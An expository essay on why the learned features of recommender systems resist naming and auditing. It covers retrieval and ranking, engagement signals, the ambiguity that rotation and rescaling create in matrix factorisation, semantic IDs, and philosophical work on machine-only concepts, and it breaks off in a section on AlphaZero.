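# Opaque learned concepts in recommender systems and the limits of auditing them

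## How recommender systems learn, and what makes a use critical

A recommender system is software that ranks items for a person by how that person will probably respond to them, or by how much they will probably help. The items can be videos on TikTok or YouTube, products in a shop, or treatments in a clinic. Modern recommender systems learn to rank from records of what people did before, and engineers write few of the ranking rules by hand. The learned patterns help predict behaviour, but they need not match any category that people use. So anyone who wants to check the system or contest one of its outputs may find nothing in it that they can name.

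In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used software to operate a new TikTok account. The software skipped the screen that asks new users for their interests, and it searched for nothing. It played cooking videos to the end and flicked past all others within two seconds. Afterwards, the account's feed held considerably more cooking videos than the feeds of fresh accounts.

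TikTok's system can learn to recommend more cooking videos to people who finish them without anyone writing a rule for it. TikTok (2023) says it treats finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest, and gives this more weight than, for example, whether the viewer and creator are in the same country. The system can then learn which videos to recommend from what other people watched. It may not have a concept of cooking at all. The researchers labelled the videos as cooking with the help of a language model, but TikTok's system may group them by their pace, their close-ups of hands, or some habit shared by the people who finish them.

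### Retrieval, then ranking

Scoring every video for every viewer would take too long, so platforms split the work. In *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, Zou and Sun (2025) review 228 papers on systems that companies had tested on live users, and point out that a method that improves recommendations is impractical if it takes minutes to return them.

The first stage, retrieval (also "candidate generation"), cuts a catalogue of millions or billions of items down to perhaps a few hundred. It often relies on embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a user or an item, and training arranges these lists so that a person ends up close to the items that suit them. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System Challenges* (2025) puts the selection this way:

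C(u) = { i ∈ I : sim(f_u, f_i) ≥ τ }

Here I is the whole catalogue, f_u and f_i represent the user and the item, sim measures how similar they are, and τ is a cut-off. Retrieval favours including too many items over too few, because later stages can remove a poor candidate but cannot recover a good one that was missed.

In the second stage a slower and more elaborate model puts the candidates in order. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) gives a compact form of it:

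π_u = Rank(C_u | H_u)

C_u is the short list of candidates (between 20 and 200 in that paper's experiments), and H_u is the user's history, an ordered list of the items they have interacted with. The formula helps explain how a feed can shift within one sitting. Each video that someone finishes adds an entry to H_u, and the model can then rank the candidates differently without retraining. How the new entry affects the ranking depends on the model's earlier training on many other people's records.

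This two-stage design has lasted. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described YouTube's system this way, and in 2026 the code documentation of X (formerly Twitter) describes much the same design, in which the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from a global pool, then ranks them all together. Many companies add further steps. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists a re-ranking stage that adjusts the order for diversity, fairness and revenue, and Zou and Sun also find ranking split into a coarse pass and a fine one. An item can be dropped at any of these steps, and an outsider can't tell from the feed which one removed it.

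### What the systems train on

Recommender systems learn from engagement signals, which are records of behaviour such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Some signals are explicit, such as following an account or marking a video "Not Interested", while others are implicit, such as letting a video run or scrolling on. According to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, platforms rely heavily on these signals because other goals are hard to connect to the choice of a single post. A company may care about revenue, or about whether its users are still happy next year, but engagement data is available immediately, for every post and in large quantities. The essay estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves records on more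 than half a million videos.

Platforms then combine several predictions into one score. Facebook's formula of 2018, which the company called "meaningful social interactions", had roughly this core:

score(u, i) = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(comment) + w₃ · P(reshare) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that user u will take that action on item i, and each w is a weight that engineers set by hand. Facebook adjusted the result for how close the user was to the person posting. X also ranks by a weighted combination of predicted engagements. YouTube's main target is expected watch time, and a video that nobody clicks on scores zero. Until 2012 YouTube ranked by clicks, which led to many misleading thumbnails. Shops have other targets. Zou and Sun distinguish systems that aim at purchases and revenue from those that aim at clicks, viewing time or satisfaction.

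All of these signals record what a person did but not why. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus spread almost certainly because a tiny share of people click on them, which is plenty by advertising standards. People who leave the page in disgust do not count against the ad. Users also pay more attention to items near the top of a feed, so a click there is evidence about both the item and where the system put it.

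### Learning a feature instead of writing a rule

In 2010 Facebook still ordered its feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which combined the user's affinity with the person posting, a weight for the type of item, and the item's age. Programmers wrote the affinity formula themselves, and they gave photos more weight than text because they judged photos more engaging. They could therefore have explained why a photo appeared at the top of someone's feed.

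Machine learning replaced hand-set weights. Engineers now choose the signals, the target and the general structure of the model, and training sets the model's internal numbers. For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.2 that a viewer will finish a bread-baking video, and the viewer finishes it, the training procedure shifts those numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction higher. After billions of such corrections, the model may well rank photos above text for one person and events above photos for another, though nobody set a weight for either. Early in 2026, X's engineers wrote that they had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from their system.

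A learned feature is a pattern in the input to which some measurable part of a model responds. If one number inside a video recommender rises whenever a cooking clip cuts quickly between shots, that pattern is a fairly local learned feature. If the same number also rises for fast-cut fitness clips and sports highlights, and the model uses it in the same way each time, the feature works as a unit across many inputs and is called a learned concept. This concept has an English name, "fast cutting", but training would have been just as likely to keep the number if no language had a word for what it tracks.

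### Transparency, explanation and audit

Public debate tends to use these terms interchangeably, but the differences between them affect what anyone can find out about a learned concept.

Transparency means disclosing facts about a system, such as which data go in, what the company optimises for, and how the code runs. TikTok's statement about finished videos is a small example. An explanation is narrower, because it accounts for a particular output, usually to the person who received it. TikTok (2022) introduced a tool called "Why this video", which shows users reasons such as their own earlier interactions. Such a reason may correctly describe what produced the recommendation, or it may only sound plausible, and users cannot tell which from the screen.

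An audit is a structured check of a system against a stated standard by someone other than its builders. Kaplan and colleagues audited TikTok for user control, testing whether people who have had enough of a topic can get rid of it with the tools TikTok provides. They ran test accounts and counted videos. To make exact copies of those accounts, they had to reverse-engineer parts of TikTok's app, but they did not need the recommendation system's code or TikTok's explanation of why it showed any video. A company could also publish all of its code without any outsider testing the feed.

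Counting the videos in a feed shows whether the feed changed and by how much, but not which learned feature caused the change. Identifying that feature requires looking inside the model or designing a much finer test from outside, and even then an auditor may find only a pattern that has no name.

### Three kinds of opacity

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons why people find these systems hard to understand. First, companies and states deliberately keep some methods secret. Second, most people lack the technical skill to read the methods that are open. Third, some opacity remains even when nothing is secret and the reader is an expert, because it arises from the characteristics of machine learning and the scale at which it has to run. Training adjusts an enormous number of values together to reduce a prediction error, whereas people reason with a few ideas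 at a time and want those ideas to mean something.

A law can force a company to disclose how its system works, and education or a hired expert can make up for missing skill. Neither removes the mismatch between optimisation over so many dimensions and human reasoning, so the discussion from here on focuses on that mismatch. If TikTok published every learned number in its system and competent engineers studied them for a year, they could reproduce, step by step, the arithmetic that put a given video in the cooking account's feed. They might still be unable to turn that arithmetic into anything the viewer would accept as a reason. Disclosure is still worth having, because nobody outside the company could study the numbers without it.

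A person can understand a recommender system's training procedure completely and still not know what it produced in a particular model. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay holds that social media algorithms are simple to understand, and that the companies' silence about details is a separate problem. This is true of the training procedure, since what engineers train the systems to do, and what data they use, can be described in a few pages. But the essay also says that matrix factorisation, an older method that represents users and items by a small set of hidden attributes, produces attributes with opaque identifiers and no human labels.

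Some scholars instead object that inscrutability is never just a technical fact, because the people in charge chose to use the tool and must have had grounds for thinking it adequate. That seems a sound point about who should answer for a system, but it doesn't help an auditor find out what a learned feature responds to.

### Critical applications

None of this is urgent for much of what recommender systems do, because most recommendations miss and people swipe past them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok.

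A critical application is a use in which a wrong output can seriously harm someone's health, livelihood or rights. Whether an application is critical depends on the use, so the same ranking model can be harmless when it recommends recipes and critical when it recommends dieting videos.

The first is the feed that affects mental health. Kaplan and colleagues included fitness among their topics partly because fitness videos can promote unrealistic body standards, and sports betting because of its links to addiction. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, rated the overall risk of TikTok's recommended content "High" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2024). This rating is a campaign group's judgement and doesn't measure how many people are harmed. The idea of a wrong output also fits feeds poorly, because one video seldom does much damage. The concern is weeks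 of similar videos, each a reasonable guess at what the viewer would watch.

A credit model scores applicants for a lender, so it is not strictly a recommender, which ranks items for a user. It is relevant here because it can learn from records of past behaviour in much the same way and form features that are just as hard to name. Burrell lists credit scoring and loan qualification alongside search engines and spam filters as consequential systems. An applicant cannot ignore a refusal the way a user can ignore a poor recommendation, and has an obvious interest in knowing the reasons for it.

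Treatment recommenders are the closest in form to ordinary recommenders, ranking drugs or procedures by predicted benefit instead of videos by predicted engagement, but their feedback is much worse. A video platform can measure within seconds whether a recommendation was good and immediately try another on the same person, whereas a clinic may wait months for an outcome and observes it only for the treatment the patient received. If a learned feature causes the system to rank the wrong drug first, the patient's record will not show how the alternative would have worked.

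## Latent factors: what a recommender learns from behaviour

Matrix factorisation is one of the simplest ways for a recommender to form features that nobody defined. Koren, Bell and Volinsky described it in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009), while their team led a contest that Netflix, then a DVD rental company, had opened in 2006. Netflix released more than 100 million star ratings from about 500,000 customers on more than 17,000 films. It offered $1 million to the first team to predict withheld ratings 10% more accurately than its own system.

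Recommenders can use features that people choose. At the internet radio service Pandora, a trained music analyst scored each song on hundreds of characteristics, so every feature had a name before the system used it. Matrix factorisation instead infers perhaps 20 to 100 features, called latent factors, from the ratings alone. Nobody decides in advance what any of them measures.

### From a table of ratings to vectors

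Imagine a table with a row for each user, a column for each film, and a rating wherever a user has rated a film. Nearly all the cells are empty, and the system has to predict what would go in them. It gives each user u an embedding, or vector, p_u, and each film i a vector q_i of the same length. The predicted rating is their dot product, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results:

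r̂_ui = q_i · p_u

With only two factors, a user might have the vector (2, 1) and a film the vector (1, 2). The film's first number measures how much of the first factor it has, and the user's first number measures how much that user likes films with a lot of it. The predicted rating is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

Training has to find these numbers. It typically starts from random ones and looks for vectors that make the following total as small as possible:

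Σ [ (r_ui − q_i · p_u)² + λ(‖q_i‖² + ‖p_u‖²) ]

The sum runs over the known ratings r_ui, and its first part is the squared error of each prediction. The second part penalises long vectors (‖q_i‖² is the sum of the squares of the film's numbers), and engineers choose λ to set the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model with many factors can fit a user's few ratings almost perfectly and predict their other ratings badly. In the example, both vectors have a squared length of 5, so the penalty is 10λ.

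One common training procedure processes the ratings one at a time. Suppose the user gave the film 5 stars, so the error is 1. The procedure adds a small multiple of the user's vector to the film's, and the same multiple of the film's vector to the user's. If the multiple is 0.05 and we leave out the penalty, the user moves to (2.05, 1.1) and the film to (1.1, 2.05), which raises the prediction from 4 to about 4.5.

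In practice the model accounts for averages before it uses the factors. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more, and a critical user called Joe gives 0.3 stars less than other people. The starting estimate for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is therefore 3.9 stars. The factors only have to explain how Joe's rating differs from this estimate.

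### Factors that people could name

Koren and colleagues thought some factors might measure comedy versus drama, others something vaguer such as quirkiness, and others could be "completely uninterpretable dimensions". When they plotted the Netflix films on the two most important dimensions, they could name both. One ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for young men (*Half Baked*, *Freddy vs. Jason*) to serious films with strong female leads (*Sophie's Choice*). The other ran from formulaic mainstream films such as *Armageddon* to quirky independent ones. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* appeared next to each other, and only a third dimension separated them.

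This is good evidence that behaviour alone can produce categories that people recognise. But accuracy kept improving as the team added factors, and their largest models had over a thousand. Naming the two most important dimensions reveals little about the rest. The team also named these two dimensions afterwards, by looking at which films lay at each end of them.

### Rotating the factors

Another problem with naming a factor is that different sets of factors can produce the same predictions. Rotating both vectors in the example by 45 degrees changes the user to (0.71, 2.12) and the film to (−0.71, 2.12). The predicted rating is still 4, but the first factor now contributes −0.5 and the second 4.5, whereas each contributed 2 before. Anyone who explained the recommendation by pointing to the first factor would give opposite accounts of two models that make identical predictions.

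The table adds films B and C and a second change, rescaling, which the next part explains. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Version | User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Scores for A, B, C | Cosine, A and B | Cosine, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 4, 5, 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
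| Rotated by 45° | (0.71, 2.12) | (−0.71, 2.12) | (0.71, 2.12) | (−2.12, 0.71) | 4, 5, 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Rescaled | (4, 0.5) | (0.5, 4) | (1, 2) | (−0.5, 4) | 4, 5, 0 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Rotation changes neither the dot products nor the lengths, so the training total is exactly the same and all rotated versions are equally good solutions. Which one training produces depends on chance, for example in the starting values. Rotation also preserves the angles and distances between films, so the space as a whole still holds information about taste. If independent films lie in one direction from mainstream ones, that direction rotates along with the films. This is why methods for finding concepts inside a model, such as sparse autoencoders, search for directions in the whole space instead of reading off the factors one by one.

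Koren and colleagues had particular axes to name because they ordered the dimensions by importance, which requires a rule for choosing them. The usual rule, singular value decomposition, takes the direction that accounts for the most variation in the scores as the first axis, then the direction that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. This makes the axes unique apart from their signs, as long as no two are equally important. However, the direction with the most variation may well blend several things that people would keep apart.

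Engineers encounter this freedom whenever they retrain a model. Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025), in *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, write that Netflix's embedding spaces have "arbitrary and uninterpretable dimensions" and are incompatible from one training run to the next. They compared the same users' vectors from two runs, the second trained on data from two weeks later. The average cosine similarity was 0.013, so the vectors seemed unrelated. It rose to 0.82 after they put both spaces into a standard form and rotated one onto the other, which shows that the two runs had learned much the same thing in different coordinates.

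Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Embedding Models Meet* that if the mean squared difference between two models' dot products is at most δ², some rotation or reflection brings their vectors within an average squared distance of √(2D) · δ, where D is the number of dimensions. They also retrained a film recommender month by month on public ratings. Without alignment, vectors from one version could not be used to find similar films in another, and rotation fixed this better than any other method they tried. So unless the company aligns its versions, an auditor who works out in March what factor 17 responds to can't assume that it responds to the same thing in April. Even with alignment, the auditor still has to work out what each factor means.

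Some differences between runs are more than rotations. *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems* (2021) points to random starting values and random sampling of the training data as causes, and warns that this instability could undermine explanations that rely on the similarity of two embeddings. Rotation alone would not affect those explanations, because it preserves similarity.

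### Rescaling the factors

If we double the user's first number and halve the second, and do the opposite to every film, the user becomes (4, 0.5) and film A becomes (0.5, 4). The score is still 2 + 2 = 4, and all the other predictions stay the same, but the angles between films change. In the table, the film closest to A is B before rescaling and C afterwards. The model predicts both before and after that the user will love B (5) and not care for C (0). A shelf of "films similar to A" could therefore switch from B to C without any change in the model's predictions for anyone.

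Whether training allows this depends on the penalty. The one that Koren and colleagues used rules it out here, because the squared lengths of the user and film A rise from 10 in total to 32.5. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, compared two penalties that are both common. They write the table of users and items as X and approximate it by XABᵀ, where the rows of B are the item vectors and the rows of XA are the user vectors:

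1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first objective penalises only the product of A and B, so stretching A and shrinking B to match doesn't change its value. This makes cosine similarity arbitrary. In the extreme case, with as many factors as items, one such scaling makes every item similar only to itself. The second objective penalises the user and item vectors separately, as Koren and colleagues did, and its solution is unique up to rotation. Rotation doesn't change angles, so the cosine similarities are unique.

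Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, so they knew which items belonged together. Under the first objective, a few reasonable choices of scaling produced very different patterns of similarity from the same data. Engineers still have a reason to use that objective, since earlier experiments found that it predicts held-out data better than the second.

Steck and colleagues leave open whether the second objective gives the best measure of similarity in practice. Stark (2015), in *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems*, had already noted that two penalties can each produce a unique set of vectors and still give different distances between the same two users. Uniqueness is useful because it makes a measurement repeatable, but someone still has to show that it measures what people mean by "similar".

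Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, a single-author preprint, that the problem is the training, not the measure. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, rescaling is no longer possible. In the example, films A and B both start with a squared length of 5, and rescaling leaves B at 5 but raises A to 16.25, which a rule fixing all lengths would forbid. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because rescaling has already changed their directions.

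The reply is right for any realistic catalogue, but its proof omits cases in which stretching one axis and shrinking another leaves every item's length unchanged. For example, the films (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can move to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both keep length 1, but their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.5. This can't happen in a catalogue with enough variety, because some other film would change length. Even then, normalising fixes only the angles between vectors. All the vectors can still rotate together, so a single factor has no more meaning than before.

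### Factors that cannot be negative

Latent factors are hard to interpret partly because their values can be negative, and it is unclear what it would mean for a film to have −0.71 of something. Non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers, so factors can only add to a score and each user looks like a mixture of groups. This rules out the 45-degree rotation, which made one of film A's numbers negative. But it allows a rotation of 10 degrees, which gives the user (1.80, 1.33) and the film (0.64, 2.14). These numbers are all positive and still produce a score of 4.

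To rule out small rotations as well, the data must contain vectors near the edges of the permitted region, with some entries at or near zero, so that any rotation pushes some number below zero. The formal version is the "sufficiently scattered" condition. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that if both the user vectors and the item vectors meet it, the factors can differ from run to run only in order and scale. But *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) lists recommender systems among the applications in which one of the two sets often fails the condition.

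The remaining freedom to rescale features can also change which feature seems to describe a user. In Stark's example, one factorisation gives a user the vector (1, ε, …, ε), where ε is tiny, so the first feature seems to describe that user. An equally good factorisation gives (ε, …, ε, 1), so the last feature does instead. Stark's own model removes some of this freedom by requiring each user's numbers to sum to 1, but his proof of uniqueness covers only a special case. It assumes that for every item and every possible rating, at least one user is certain to give the item that rating.

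Non-negative factors also tend to predict less well. Wilhelm, Mohr and Michiels (2021) avoid this in *An Interpretable Model for Collaborative Filtering Using an Extended Latent Dirichlet* by training an ordinary model and then converting it. The conversion splits every factor into a positive and a negative half and adds a constant large enough to make all the item numbers non-negative. In the example, the user (2, 1) becomes (2, 1, 0, 0). With a constant of 2, film A becomes (3, 4, 1, 0) and film C becomes (1, 4, 3, 0). Their scores are now 10 and 6 instead of 4 and 0. Every film's score for this user rises by the same 6, so the ranking doesn't change.

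Any factorisation can be written without minus signs, so their absence doesn't by itself show that the factors mean something to people. Wilhelm and colleagues tested whether users' choices fitted the groups that the model assigned to them. On film ratings held out from training, the fit was better than chance but weak (an effect size of 0.16, against 0.61 on the training data). These tests check whether the groups predict behaviour, but not whether a person could say what a group has in common.

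### Neural networks

A two-tower model replaces the fixed vectors with two neural networks. One turns data about a user, such as viewing history, into a vector, and the other does the same with data about an item. The model still scores the pair by a dot product, so applying the same rotation to the outputs of both networks leaves the scores unchanged.

Neural networks don't make matters much worse for the final vectors, even though they can bend a space as well as rotate it. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) shows that, given sufficiently varied data, two models that turn such dot products into probabilities and predict the same probabilities have vectors that differ only by an invertible linear map, which can rotate, stretch and skew the space but can't bend it. Bouhsine accepts that two-tower models without normalisation have the rescaling problem, and Steck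 and colleagues expect it to be at least as bad in deep models as in simple ones, because different layers often have different penalties. Fixing the vectors' lengths during training removes the rescaling but not the rotation.

Transformers that read a user's history of actions in order have the same property at their final step. Zielnicki and Hsiao point out that the output of the second-to-last layer acts as the user's vector, and the weights of the last layer act as the item vectors. The similarity of 0.013 that they measured between runs came from a transformer.

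*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves, under idealised conditions, that training a model of this type determines its final representation only up to a linear map and the addition of a component that the scoring step ignores. This component can contain any pattern without affecting any recommendation. An investigator who finds something troubling in the final layer therefore still needs to check whether it influences the ranking.

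### Learned item codes

Older recommenders give each item an arbitrary number, such as #892 for a book, and learn a vector for each number. In *IDs That Mean Something*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trace a shift from these numbers towards "semantic IDs", short sequences of codes that a trained model derives from an item's text, images or audio, and often from user behaviour. One example, from *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation* (2026), is (6, 102, 47). Similar items share codes, so a system can recommend a new video before anyone has watched it.

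*Semantic IDs for Recommender Systems at Snapchat* (Ju, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to make the codes. A model first turns the item into a vector. It then finds the best match in a learned list of vectors, called a codebook, and uses the position of that match as the first code. It subtracts the match from the item's vector, finds the best match for the remainder in a second codebook, and so on.

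For example, suppose the first codebook contains (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the second contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). Film A, at (1, 2), is closest to the first entry in the first codebook. The remainder is (0, 1), the second entry in the second codebook, so A's code is 1-2. B's code is 1-1 and C's is 2-2. A and C share their second code, yet the user in the example scores them 4 and 0, so a later code means little without the ones before it. *Not All Branches Are Equal* (2026) compared pairs of real items whose codes agreed in different positions, and concluded that the codes behave like paths in a tree rather than a set of independent attributes.

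Companies already use these codes widely. In 2025 YouTube launched a system that generates the codes of videos to recommend (*PLUM*, 2025). The Chinese video platform Kuaishou deployed a similar system, described in *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), in feeds with 400 million daily users. In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, the new system's simplest version matched the whole existing system on time spent in the app. Kuaishou then extended the approach to shopping (Li, Zhou and colleagues, *OneMall*, 2026). The map service AMap uses codes to recommend places on its homepage, and *HF-SID* (2026) reports that a better set of codes raised conversions there by 6.7% but clicks by only 0.7%.

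The codes remove the ambiguity that comes from rotation, since rotating the items and the codebooks together leaves every code the same. An auditor can also list all the items that share a code, which is easier to examine than a position on an axis. But codes made from rescaled vectors would probably group the films differently, because film A is closer to B before rescaling and closer to C afterwards. And once a recommender takes the codes as input, it learns an embedding for each of them, so the same ambiguity returns inside the model.

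The code numbers are arbitrary. When engineers rebuild the codes from newer data, code 6 can be assigned to a different group of items. *Mitigating Collaborative Semantic ID Staleness in Generative Retrieval* (2026) proposes matching each new code to an old one so that the existing model can still use them. An audit that refers to a code needs to record the codebook version.

The codes also lose detail. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026) finds that they preserve the broad organisation of a catalogue but blur the differences between neighbouring items. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) compared several designs and found that none preserved neighbourhoods best on every measure. Sometimes several items get exactly the same code. When Ju and colleagues used three codebooks of 64 entries on a set of Amazon beauty products, only 65% of the codes were unique,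 compared with 93% with 1,024 entries. Snapchat chooses among videos with the same code by simple rules, such as total viewing time. At this last step, people can again state the reason for a choice, but it explains only why one video was chosen over others with the same code.

Some engineers try to link the codes to language. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a shopping system that stores each item's codes next to its text and category, and trains the model to produce the text from the codes and the codes from the text. A reader can then see what kind of product a code stands for. But the text describes the product, so if the codes also reflect who bought it, the text may not explain why two products share a code.

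## What it means for a learned concept to have no human counterpart

An unlabelled feature in a recommender may track a familiar concept or one that no person has ever thought of. The difference matters to an auditor because better tools can recover a familiar concept from a model's numbers, but they are little help if nobody can understand what they recover.

### Four cases and four tests

An unlabeled feature in a video recommender could be a familiar concept spread over many numbers. The model may represent cooking with several numbers rather than one, just as rotating the Netflix factors would spread the contrast between lowbrow comedies and serious dramas over several of them. People already have a word for such a concept and only need to find the direction that matches it in the space of those numbers.

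A learned concept with no human counterpart could be a combination that nobody has named, though one sentence can describe it. An example is silent clips under 30 seconds in which a pair of hands makes something and the finished object appears at the start.

A learned concept with no human counterpart could be one that people lack but can learn. Someone new to wine may need to taste a dozen glasses before they can pick out a corked one, and no description could replace the tasting. Similarly, a person might understand a recommender system's feature only after watching a few hundred videos with and without it.

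A concept is machine-only if people have no matching concept, whether or not they could learn it. People might be unable to learn some machine-only concepts from any number of examples, perhaps because the concept depends on a weighted sum of several hundred details of each video.

Four questions help to tell these cases apart.

| What the feature is | Can a person name it? | Predict when it is active? | Be taught it? | Use it? |
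|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar concept spread over many numbers | Yes, with an existing word | Yes | No need | Yes |
| A combination nobody has named | Only by describing it | Yes, given the description | Yes, in a sentence | Yes |
| A concept people lack but can learn | Not at first | Only after teaching | Yes, from examples | Only after teaching |
| A concept people cannot learn | Only with an arbitrary label | No | No | No |

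Prediction is the easiest of these to score. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value for any input is given by some function of the machine. Examples include whether a given neuron is active and whether the model would rate an answer as good. An experimenter can show a person new inputs, ask whether the concept is present in each, and compare the answers with the values that function gives.

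The test result depends heavily on the choice of videos. If a feature is active in 1% of videos, a person who always predicts that it is inactive will be right 99% of the time. Someone who thinks the feature means "fitness" may do well on ordinary clips but fail on extreme dieting clips, if the feature is also active on those. A good test therefore includes videos where the obvious word fits but the feature is inactive, or the reverse.

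Passing these tests shows that people can learn the concept, but failing them is weaker evidence that they can't, because a better teacher or another month might have changed the result. The result also depends on who takes the test, since a concept that a chess champion can learn may be beyond a club player.

### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words, or neologisms, for what machines have learned. Their argument has roughly these steps:

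1. People and machines divide the world into different concepts.
2. To understand or control a machine, people have to be able to refer to its concepts.
3. Existing words stand for human concepts, so they misdescribe the machine's.
4. A full account of the machine's arithmetic is too detailed to use, and a remark about its general behaviour is too vague. Words that last in a language tend to fall between these extremes.
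5. So people should coin words for machine concepts, and teach machines words for human ones.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume the first step and illustrate it with a move by the program AlphaGo, the 37th of its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and the authors suggest that it followed a general pattern people had not thought of. One surprising move is weak evidence for a concept, because a concept has to apply in many positions.

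Their example for the third step is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017, a single unit whose activity tracked the positive or negative tone of sentences reasonably well. Calling it "sentiment" encourages readers to assume that it always matches their own idea of sentiment. A new label such as "sentiment_M" (M for machine) would remind them that it probably doesn't.

This is a sensible precaution where small differences matter. An auditor who labels a feature "fitness" could miss that dieting videos also activate it. But a longer label, "fitness and extreme dieting", would fix this problem just as well as a new word. The third step shows that one familiar word can mislead, but not that familiar words can't be combined into an accurate description.

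Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a new word doesn't bring understanding with it. They borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who wrote of things that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. A useful new word should refer to something within that range.

### Alien content

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine encountering a concept with no translation. In their example, people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports, social media and many other sources, and identifies one crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances. The factor might be a parasite, which would be easy to name, or it might fit none of our categories, in which case we would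 struggle even to work out what sort of thing to look for.

Cappelen and Dever argue that we might see that a system sorts things into categories and still have no category that sorts them the same way. They are replying to the traditional objection that we can translate anything we can recognise as meaningful, by observing how the other party behaves and finding the best match in our own language. Their reply seems right, since engineers can measure exactly how strongly a learned feature responds to every video without having a word that picks out the same videos.

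Cappelen and Dever describe two ways of coping with a concept that has no human counterpart. One is to build a bridge by finding a human concept that is similar to the machine's or overlaps with it. "Fitness" would be a bridge to the feature that also covers dieting. The other is to take the concept into our own language with a new word, which could work in two ways. The word "gloobish" might just mean "has whatever feature makes the system's red light flash". Anyone can introduce a word like that without learning anything new. Or "gloobish" might come to mean the property itself, as a word does for people who have really acquired the concept. Cappelen and Dever leave open what it would take to acquire a machine's concept in this way.

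Being able to name a learned concept is too easy a test, on its own, of whether it has a human counterpart. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the whole calculation. She points to one neuron, which has produced the number 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank answers that it means nothing by itself. Suppose the bank then coined the word "gloobish" for people who score highly on that neuron, and told Lucie that it had refused her for being gloobish. The statement could be true, but she would not know what to change or dispute.

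Cappelen and Dever call their work exploratory, and they mainly want to show that alien content is possible. Even if it is possible, real systems may not contain much of it.

### Do alien concepts matter to behaviour?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the question in terms of sets. Let C_M be the concepts that a machine can use and C_H the concepts that its human interpreter understands. The machine's extra concepts are C_M \ C_H, which means everything in C_M that is not in C_H. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. The rest are alien concepts, C_A, which affect the machine's computation and which people fundamentally cannot understand:

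C_A ⊂ C_M \ C_H

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings, depends on C_A being small or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that neural networks with general intelligence have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. In a stronger version, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything important in how such an intelligence behaves. In a weaker version, they can understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that any version is true, and they invite others to prove or refute the conjecture.

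The conjecture could hold because a model has hardly any alien concepts, or because it has thousands that barely affect its output. Either would help a researcher who wants to explain most of what the model does. An auditor has a harder task, because a concept that hardly changes the average ranking could still determine what a small group of vulnerable viewers sees.

The conjecture also assumes that people have plenty of time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools. An auditor with six weeks, or an applicant with a letter of refusal, has much less time and help. Even if a concept is learnable in principle, everyone who needs to understand a particular decision could still be unable to learn it.

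### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the program that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

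They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal space. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves, so each position provides a line of play that it chose and others that it considered worse. If a concept explains the choice, the chosen line should score higher on v at every step. Schut and colleagues therefore solved this problem:

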